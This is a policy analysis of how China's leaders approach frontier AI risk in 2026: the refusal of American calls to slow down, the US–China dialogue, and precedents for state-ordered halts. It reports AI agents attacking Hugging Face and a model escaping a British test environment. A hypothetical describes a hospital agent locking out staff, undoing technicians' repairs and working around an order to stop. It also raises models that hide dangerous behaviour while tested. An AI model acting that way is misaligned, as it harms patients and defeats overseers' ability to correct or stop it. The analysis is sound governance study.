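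The essay explains why a minister can be alarmed about AI without wanting China to slow down. Pausing Chinese training would not reduce the risk of American models breaking into Chinese power stations, and might leave China with weaker tools for defence. Concern for regime security is likewise a reason for tighter supervision of what people do with AI rather than for slowing development. None of the dangers Chen is known to have raised would obviously shrink if Chinese developers trained smaller models.

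Other officials were worried about Chinese systems as well. The updated governance framework of 14 September, with its warning about recursive self-improvement, applied to Chinese developers. So did a policy on AI agents that the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry had issued in May. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes what it asks for:

- Developers have to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, stepping in, blocking it and recovering from it.
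- They have to guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and weaknesses in their systems.
- Users should know what an agent decides on its own, and should keep the final say.

China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy that helped write a framework for frontier risks, told Reuters that it would be the first such standard in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, which is almost exactly what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

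The agent policy deserves more weight than the speeches because it is aimed at domestic industry and sets out what companies should do. It resembles the railway signal checks after the Wenzhou crash. But it covers only agents in use, so a developer could follow all of it and still train a much larger model.

### Why the warnings and the refusal fit together

Chinese officials and Amodei agreed on many points. Tse told Reuters that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. Beijing objected separately to who set the terms and to slowing down as the remedy.

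The objection to the terms is understandable. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would have slowed by no more than their lead, while the curbs slowed China by more. China would have fallen further behind in exchange for a promise to negotiate later, when the United States would be in a stronger position. The terms had not improved by November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

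The objection to slowing is less explicit in the September replies, but it runs through Chinese policy. Reuters reports that policymakers treat AI as powerful but governable, and rely on technical standards, security assessments and duties on developers. They have not proposed anything like embedded evaluators. According to Mint, senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not called for a slower pace, so no Chinese counterpart to Altman was pressing the government to reconsider.

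A country that is behind also has a reason to dislike a speed limit like the one Amodei proposed, even a fair one. If both sides halved their rate of progress, the gap in ability would stay the same size, but a Chinese developer that now needs seven months to reach today's American frontier would need 14. Under a fixed ceiling, Chinese developers could catch up, because the Americans would reach it first and stop.

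Beijing's refusal is weak evidence that China's leaders would reject an equal limit that Washington had accepted first, because nobody offered them one. They refused a private company's plan to widen the American lead. The American government rejected the slowdown on the same day as the Chinese foreign ministry, so China had no American restraint to match. Trump said a slowdown would help China, while Global Times said it would help America.

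Beijing's response is some evidence that its leaders did not want a mutual slowdown. They could have proposed their own terms that week, such as a limit on both countries' largest training runs, and used the offer to embarrass President Trump, who had just ruled out slowing. The offer would have carried little risk, because Trump was almost certain to refuse. China Daily's editors instead proposed cooperation without mentioning the pace of development.

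### The summit of 24 September

Xi and Trump met in Washington ten days later. Their teams had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations just before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). As part of a broader package, the leaders agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The package also included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

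The two governments used different terms for the talks. Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called them the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the foreign ministry's statement that it "respects the US side's wording", which neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version. The American name does not show that the talks were about superintelligence as researchers use the word, meaning systems far more capable than people. Trump had decided that it was a better name for AI.

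Neither the US nor China agreed to slow AI development. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested topics that fell well short of a slowdown, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo welcomed the dialogue and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

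The agreement was also less new than it looked, because Trump and Xi had already agreed at their Beijing summit in May to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported at the time that Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from such groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the talks might go better if the two sides discussed chip exports in separate meetings. The governments have largely done this, whereas Amodei's plan combined the two subjects.

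The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, but there is no public sign that it did. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites an early December report in the South China Morning Post that found the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. The newspaper noted that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi and Trump met there, and the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but this promise was not itself a round of talks. Officials may have met privately, but neither government announced any result.

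The incident channel, meant to calm serious incidents before they escalate, could matter more than the dialogue if it ever works. The White House gave no starting date, and the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Either government might also lack information to share. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so an American official would at first have had nothing useful to tell Beijing. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident, the central government would have to learn of it before it could report it.

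### The World AI Cooperation Organization

While the bilateral talks stalled, China went ahead with its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025, and China's legislature ratified its founding agreement on 6 November 2026. For Beijing, the organization addresses the problem China Daily's editors complained of, because China helps write the membership rules. It also suits Xi's effort to present China to developing countries as a pioneer of open-source AI and a partner in governing the technology.

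It is unclear whether the organisation could ever impose a limit on frontier training. When Xinhua announced the ratification, it mentioned no power over developers. An organisation devoted to cooperation will attract governments that want access to AI and have little reason to vote for less of it. The leading companies are American, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A cap adopted without Washington would bind China but not the United States, which is roughly the arrangement that Amodei had proposed and Beijing had just refused.

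China can still put forward proposals through the organisation. If the organisation's first work programme includes shared tests for dangerous capabilities, that will be a sign that Beijing wants to use it for safety. A programme of training courses and cheap models would suggest that Beijing's aims are diplomacy and trade.

### Chinese scientists on both sides

On 2 December the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore held a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Xinhua reported that Shen Xiangyang, chair of the host university's council, said in the opening speeches that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. The panellists made sharper remarks, which Kanchwala quotes from the South China Morning Post.

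Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. His position is closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggested. In November Amodei had asked for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but had called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

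Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the session, raised the problem that companies building leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they set. If he is right, a restriction that applies only once a system has rewritten its goals would come too late. Officials would have to act on warning signs instead, and would sometimes stop systems that would have been harmless.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to determine the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and continues to innovate, and he called for mandatory incident reporting. He also suggested that China and the United States make the incident channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report. This would be the easiest of the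 Chinese experts' proposals that day for the two governments to adopt, since neither would have to give up any capability.

Other Chinese scientists have gone much further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the March 2023 open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He also signed that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and told the UN Security Council that this risk existed in both the short and the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

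Yao also joined Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in signing a statement of red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The official framework now lists a similar idea as a risk that calls for vigilance, so the scientists have had some influence on what officials worry about, but no documented influence on how fast companies may train.

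Yi Zeng and Yao hold prominent posts and help lead China's AI safety association, and the state has not punished them for saying that AI might kill everyone. Chinese scientists cannot speak this freely on subjects where the Party has settled its line. So Beijing seems to treat loss of control over AI as an open question on which advisers may disagree in public, though its leaders clearly favor development.

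### Promising signals or positioning

Much of the optimistic case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), issued in July, collects official statements and scientists' warnings as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. Three of the officials' statements go beyond general support for governance:

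- Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".
- Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", which he compared to a grey rhino, meaning an obvious threat that everyone ignores.
- Xi asked in July 2026 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

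The list is useful because its statements span three years and come from senior officials. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, which would have to approve any real halt. Zhang's remark about a stop button is the closest Chinese diplomacy has come to accepting that someone may have to switch a system off, but he was talking about people's ability to stop AI in a crisis and did not propose limiting development beforehand.

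Sceptics answer that China says these things to improve its position. A country that is behind gains from rules that constrain the leading country, and from looking more responsible than a rival whose president calls the danger a hoax. Nearly every official statement in MIRI's list comes from an international stage or document, which supports the sceptics. MIRI also overstates the safety association's role by counting it as China's own AI safety institute. None of the official statements proposes that China or anyone else develop AI more slowly.

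The sceptics are right about that list, but September's evidence was different. Chen's warning, the CAC's concern about models that break out of their test environments, and the agent policy were aimed at least partly at Chinese officials and companies. A government interested only in its image would not need them. Concern for image also does not rule out a deal. China supported the principle that people, not AI, must control nuclear weapons when Xi met President Biden in November 2024, and both sides can keep a promise even if it was made partly for show.

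That agreement didn't require either government to give up anything it wanted, though. A limit on frontier training would require China to give up a great deal, and the closest comparison, Amodei's proposal, tied that sacrifice to an American advantage. Beijing's response would be most informative if the offer dropped that condition and came from a government that had already restrained its own companies. Until Washington makes such an offer, MIRI's signals and the September refusals are both compatible with a leadership that has not decided.

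## When the power to halt would be used on frontier AI

China's leaders have not decided whether to limit frontier AI, but a disaster could force them to decide quickly. Since 2011, Chinese officials have stopped, slowed or narrowed something valuable in the eight cases below. In four of these cases, they acted within weeks of the event that prompted the decision.

### Eight cases compared

The numbers in the table refer to five levels of restraint: limits on speech (1), permission before release (2), limits on publishing or exporting weights (3), removal of dangerous capabilities (4), and a cap or pause on training (5). For industries other than AI, they mark the nearest equivalent restraint.

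| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Main motive | Level reached | Time to act | Cost accepted | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail, 2011 | Fatal crash at Wenzhou | State Council | Safety and public anger | 5, for new lines only | 18 days | Embarrassment; little lost investment | Slowdown into 2012; 300 km/h limit until 2017 | Renewed funding; a new train |
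| Nuclear power, 2011 | Fukushima | State Council | Safety | 5, for new plants only | 5 days | Upgrades of 80 billion yuan; missed capacity targets | 19 months; inland sites still closed | A safety plan with stricter standards |
| Platform companies, 2020–22 | Jack Ma's speech before Ant's listing; Didi's New York listing | Party leadership and regulators | Financial risk, data security, obedience | 2 | Days to two weeks | Fines of over 26 billion yuan; investors' losses | About 20 months | Weak economy; companies complied |
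| Tutoring and gaming, 2021 | Parents' complaints | Party and State Council; the games regulator | Social policy | Closure for tutoring, 2 for games | No single starting point; orders took effect within two days | $77 billion of share value in a week; mass lay-offs | Main rules still in force; licence freeze nine months | Only the licence freeze ended, as companies changed and the economy weakened |
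| Generative AI rules, 2023 | ChatGPT | CAC and six other bodies | Control of information | 1 and 2 | Under five months to a draft | Chatbots some months late | Still in force | Not ended |
| Travel curbs on AI staff, 2025–26 | DeepSeek's success; the Manus sale | Several agencies, by private notice | Protecting know-how | None of the five | About 18 months from warnings to permits that cover families | Engineers may leave early | Still in force | Not ended |
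| Curbs on buying Nvidia chips, 2025–26 | Washington's decision to allow sales again | CAC and other agencies | Self-reliance | Partly 5, through scarcer computing | Weeks | Slower frontier training | In force in late November 2026 | Not ended |
| Draft model export controls, 2026 | No single event | Commerce and science ministries | Protecting technology, with some safety | 3; some companies moved to 4 | About three months from industry talks to draft | Paperwork; weaker cyber functions | Not final in early December 2026 | Not ended |

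Most of these columns would be empty for two other episodes. The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight has so far led to guidance and pledges, and Beijing responded to the American calls for a slowdown with statements.

In rail, nuclear power, platforms, tutoring and gaming, the state could move fast because it already controlled things companies needed, such as construction approvals, stock market listings and licences, and did not have to win a court case first. Foreign competitors could not take Chinese companies' business while those companies waited. Officials mostly eased off when companies had met their demands or when the economy needed help.

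In all four AI cases, officials were reacting to an American chatbot, a Chinese success or an American decision on chips, not to an accident. They mainly wanted to control information or protect Chinese technology, and they avoided restricting training as far as they could. For example, they exempted research from the 2023 rules and let companies apply for Nvidia chips to train models.

The comparison is biased because the table contains only industries that the state restrained. In most dangerous industries, officials correct faults while work goes on. The State Council's emergency-management plan for 2026 to 2030, summarised in Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030*, calls for safety improvements in key industries and for "resolutely curbing" major accidents. Such a plan is meant for mines and factories that stay open. The eight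 cases therefore probably make a halt look more likely than it is.

### Five conditions, and how frontier AI measures up

The earlier halts began either with a visible harm that people blamed on an industry or with a challenge to the Party's authority. Either was enough. The nuclear power halt involved no defiance of the Party, and Ant had caused no deaths when officials acted against it. Whether officials went through with a halt seems to have depended on its cost, on whether a rival would gain, and on whether they could see and stop the activity.

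Frontier AI has not yet done visible harm in China on the scale of Wenzhou. The closest events of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face and Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment, happened abroad, and few people in China had reason to notice. Blame would also be harder to assign than it was at Wenzhou, where investigators could examine a fuse. If an AI system gave a patient the wrong drug, the hospital, the software supplier and the model's developer could each blame the others.

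Officials take threats to Party rule seriously, but they already have tools for policing dissent, so Webster does not expect this concern to end open weights. Officials might want more than those tools if a developer refused an instruction, as the CAC accused Didi of doing, or if they came to believe that a model might act against the state without being told to.

China's economy could bear a short halt, since few jobs depend on the next training run. A pause of a few months would cost less than the tutoring ban. A halt of a year or more would put investors and chipmakers in trouble, and the cost of a halt will rise if DeepSeek and Moonshot go public in 2027.

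The hardest condition to meet is that a halt must not help a rival. Of the eight cases, only the 2023 rules and the chip curbs risked helping American developers pull ahead, and officials took care to protect frontier training in both. Beijing also expected the chip curbs to bring more computing power later, which a safety pause would not do.

Officials could stop a training run by cutting the power to its data centre, but they would find it harder to see a reason to, because a run looks much the same from outside whether its results are reassuring or alarming. So frontier AI today meets the cost condition for a short pause, half meets the condition about seeing and stopping, and does not meet the rest.

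### Disasters that could bring a halt

A deadly accident at home would very probably lead officials to withdraw the product, inspect similar ones and stop approving new ones. This would be a level 2 response. The closest precedent is the Wenzhou train crash, after which the State Council froze new railway projects but let existing work continue. Angela Zhang expects Chinese regulators to notice problems late and then overcorrect, which suggests that officials might go further. But an accident would usually involve one product with no obvious connection to the next flagship model. A ban on training would also do nothing to reassure frightened users, whereas slower trains reassured passengers.

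Beijing's response to an AI-driven attack on Chinese infrastructure would depend most on where the model came from. If investigators traced the attack to a Chinese open-weight model, the commerce ministry could stop granting automatic licences for publishing weights, and developers would have to remove attack skills, which some have begun to do. Those measures would reach levels 3 and 4. Webster thinks such an attack is a more plausible trigger than dissent. However, the Hugging Face attack supports Chinese developers' argument that open models help defenders. According to CNA, the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models were less useful for the work. An attack with an American model would probably make Beijing want stronger Chinese models.

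A loss-of-control incident at a Chinese laboratory is the domestic event most likely to lead to level 5, though probably for only one company. If a model under training copied itself to outside servers and its developer could not find every copy, the CAC would surely send officials in, as it did over the suspected data leak at DeepSeek and Moonshot, and they would have good reason to stop the run. If the company had hidden the incident, officials would treat it much as they treated Didi. Officials appear prepared to think in these terms. According to CNA, an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained the 2025 governance framework's principle of "preventing loss of control" as a guard against risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

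However, China issued no public order after Kimi K3's escape in Britain. The escape did no damage outside the test, so it shows only that a small incident was not enough to prompt one. An order against a single developer would fit the exception that government adviser Gao Wen made for systems that rewrite their own goals. To stop the whole industry, leaders would have to conclude that the fault lay in how all developers train models, and rival developers would work hard to persuade them otherwise.

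Beijing has acted on foreign disasters before. Within five days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the State Council stopped approving reactors, without relying on the Emergency Response Law. That law would be of little help after an AI accident abroad, because for foreign incidents it covers harm to Chinese people and organisations and puts the foreign ministry in charge. After a grave AI accident in the United States, officials would probably inspect Chinese laboratories and demand tests for whatever had gone wrong, which could delay new models (level 2) and force developers to weaken some of them (level 4).

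The July attack on Hugging Face was a mild test of this trigger. Officials issued warnings but did not limit training. The attack killed nobody, so their response is weak evidence of what they would do after something much worse. Even then, some officials would see an opening to overtake a damaged rival, which Japan's reactor accident did not offer.

Mass job loss would worry the leadership a great deal, but it would probably do least to slow frontier AI. Worries about employment helped end the platform crackdown in 2022, which fits Singer and Sheehan's account. Stopping the next training run would not restore jobs that existing models had already replaced. Beijing would more likely press employers to keep staff or restrict the use of AI in particular occupations, and neither measure is on the scale of restraint. The strongest counterargument is that unemployed graduates could protest, which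 would make job loss a matter of the Party's own security. Even then, slowing adoption would address the grievance far more directly than slowing research.

### What would change if the race changed

A verified American slowdown would remove the greatest obstacle, and it is the only trigger on this list that could plausibly lead to a cap on the whole Chinese industry without a disaster. Beijing's willingness would depend largely on the type of cap. If Washington capped training runs at the size of Grok 4's, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach that size, so Beijing could accept the cap and give up almost nothing. A cap on capability would constrain them sooner, after about seven months if they stayed their average distance behind American developers.

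The difficult decision would come when Chinese developers reached the ceiling. They would have caught up with the United States for the first time, and their government would have to tell them to stop. Chinese leaders might then want an open-ended lead, as Zilan Qian found Washington does. They would also want proof that American laboratories had stopped. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide some evidence, but Beijing would not be satisfied with evaluators chosen by American companies.

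None of the eight precedents covers a mutual limit. The closest parallel, the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons, required neither country to give anything up. MIRI thinks Beijing would go further, and the September refusals do little to show whether it would, because nobody had offered an equal limit. Xi would also need to present an announced cap as a Chinese proposal, since one that looked imposed would be hard to defend at home.

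Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese officials regulate more when they feel strong, which implies tighter control if China took the lead. The draft export controls already fit this pattern, since a model can be subject to licensing because it ranks in the world top ten. A Chinese lead would also remove much of the reason for giving models away. It would probably bring level 3, with weights kept in China, and stricter supervision of the companies.

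It is less certain whether a lead would make level 5 more likely. A country that is ahead can slow down with less risk, but Trump rejected a slowdown while the United States was ahead. Chinese leaders would have the same fear of being overtaken, and fewer domestic critics would challenge it.

### The powers already available

AI entered China's emergency planning in February 2025, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Overall Emergency Response Plan. The plan lists AI safety among the things officials should monitor, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets. AI incidents are not one of its four types of emergency, which are natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social safety" incidents such as terrorism or riots.

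Officials would therefore classify an AI incident by its effects. The plan counts cybersecurity and data incidents as accidents, alongside nuclear accidents, and the CAC coordinates the response to them. The Party leadership and the State Council decide how to handle the most serious emergencies. Under the plan, officials must decisively raise the response level for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous.

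The legal powers come from the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in June 2024. Its text mentions AI only as a technology that can help in emergency work. After an accident, the government in charge can:

- restrict or ban the use of equipment and close premises;
- suspend business activities that could make the harm worse;
- require companies to hand over information needed for the response.

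In a social safety incident, the government can also take control of an area's electricity supply. This is the law's clearest basis for switching off a data centre, but a malfunctioning model would first have to count as something like a riot or a terrorist attack. A company that failed to prevent a serious incident would pay a fine of at most 1 million yuan ($150,000), though officials could also order it to close.

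The November 2026 amendment added nothing on AI. Xinhua listed the law among 15 that legislators amended on 6 November, but their decision changed only one phrase in it. Departments at provincial level and above must still draw up plans for building emergency response systems, but those in counties and cities no longer have to.

These powers suit a short halt but would be a poor basis for a lasting cap on training. The law requires measures to be proportionate to the danger, and the government must lift them once it has contained the threat. The government could use the powers against a system that was causing harm, or against a training run closely connected with an accident.

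The CAC could keep new models from the public without emergency law by no longer accepting filings, much as the games regulator stopped issuing licences. CNA points to the months of waiting in 2023 as evidence that China will delay a technology until its rules are ready. However, a freeze on filings would not restrict training.

The government can halt training itself only through its control over data centres. The NDRC can delay new data centres and grid operators can cut power to existing ones, but only if the sites are in China and the provinces that worked to attract them cooperate. The Politburo Standing Committee would not need a statute to order this, so the practical limits matter more than the legal ones.

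### A hospital network goes down

Suppose that in 2027 hospitals in an inland province use a Chinese company's AI agent to manage beds, prescriptions and software updates. One morning, while trying to repair a fault, the agent locks staff out of patient records in 60 hospitals and keeps undoing technicians' attempts to restore access. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances go elsewhere and several patients die.

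On the first day, few people would know that an agent was responsible. Technicians would probably suspect criminals demanding a ransom. Local governments would have to report to higher authorities at once, and the provincial leadership would normally take command. The CAC would deal with the network and the health commission with the patients. Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) reported that the revised law raised penalties for authorities that respond badly and tightened surveillance of media coverage. The higher penalties would push local officials to report quickly, but the tighter surveillance would make it harder for journalists to build the kind of pressure that followed Wenzhou.

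Under the plan, officials are expected to hold a press conference within 24 hours of a major incident, so they would probably speak before they knew the cause. Meanwhile the province would disconnect the hospitals and stop them from using the agent. If the agent ran on the developer's own servers, the developer could switch it off everywhere within minutes. If the hospitals ran open weights on their own machines, as many public bodies did with DeepSeek's R1, each would have to shut down its own copy. Hospitals in other provinces might have the same fault without knowing it.

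Over the first month, the response would depend on what investigators found. If they found evidence of a foreign attacker, the Ministry of State Security would take charge and Chinese developers would mostly be left alone. If the hospitals had given the agent far too much access, officials would punish managers and the company that installed it. The most serious finding would be that the agent had recognised the order to stop and worked around it. Three ministries called this "operational loss of control" in the policy on agents they issued in May 2026.

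In that case the CAC would probably suspend filings for new agents and send inspectors to hospitals, power companies and railways. Other developers would switch off similar functions before anyone told them to, as ByteDance and Alibaba did with their humanlike agents. The State Council would have reason to take over, since the patients, the developer and the data centre might be in different provinces. It could order the developer to stop training the agent's successor until it had explained the fault. Extending that order to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would be a much larger step. Those companies would reply that their systems were different and that no American company was stopping.

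A year later, investigators would have published a report naming the people at fault, as they did five months after Wenzhou. China would have finished the mandatory safety standard for agents that it began drafting in 2026, probably in a stricter form. Filings would have resumed. A freeze on agents would probably be shorter than the nine-month freeze on game licences, because models go out of date quickly. One rule might last for many years, such as a ban on agents changing a hospital's systems without a person's approval. Like the ban on inland reactors, it would restrict the technology in one place and let it grow everywhere else.

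By this estimate, several deaths and a proven case of disobedience would stop frontier training at one company for a few months. The estimate could be too low. A second incident at a different developer in the same year would make it much harder to blame one company, and evidence that the agent had copied itself beyond the hospitals would frighten leaders more than the deaths.

### A danger that gives no warning

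The scenario assumes an accident small enough to recover from and clear enough to learn from, but the most serious danger from AI might not produce one. According to CNA, the 2025 governance framework describes a sudden leap in an AI system's intelligence, after which it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. A system that could tell when people were testing it might also behave well until it was able to resist them. A government that responds to events would then act too late, because there would be no earlier accident like the Wenzhou train crash to prompt it.

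Chinese officials sometimes act before harm reaches them. They froze reactor approvals after an accident in another country, and they stopped Ant's listing before any failure of its loans had hurt the banks. Emergency law also covers prevention. Governments can declare a warning period when an accident becomes more likely, and under the 2025 plan they can suspend business and production during that period if necessary, as the law allows. Provincial governments must register and inspect sources of danger and order precautions. Xinhua reported that the State Council's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for a system centred on "pre-emptive prevention".

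But somebody has to measure the danger before issuing a warning. Flood officials have river gauges, and nuclear regulators knew what a loss of cooling does to a reactor. China has published no warning levels for AI, and the 2026 to 2030 plan deals with workplace accidents and natural disasters. Xue Lan's concern also applies here, since companies may not know in advance when a model will become dangerous.

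The nuclear case is also less reassuring because officials suspended approvals only after Fukushima, even though the State Council's own research office had already warned that the industry was expanding too fast. Chinese scientists' warnings about AI may likewise influence the rules that follow a catastrophe without preventing one.

Reports of near misses could help leaders notice dangers that build up gradually. If developers had to disclose every escape from a test environment, a leadership that reacts to events would have small ones to act on. The national AI law may require incident reports, and etnet describes draft data rules that would make AI companies set up emergency procedures for harmful output. None of these measures would detect a dangerous model that made no visible mistakes.

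For that danger, only a limit set in advance would work, such as a ceiling on training compute or a restriction on using AI systems to improve their successors. On 16 October 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that asked officials to assess AI risks and hold the "bottom line" on safety, Lianhe Zaobao reported. The meeting also called for deeper adoption of AI throughout the economy and did not specify where the line was. The draft export controls published that day use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only to decide which models need a licence to leave the country.

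The objection therefore largely holds. None of the eight cases shows China's leaders halting an industry they valued because of a forecast alone. To do so with frontier AI, they would have to trust the forecast enough to accept falling behind the United States, or have an agreement with Washington that let them halt without falling behind.
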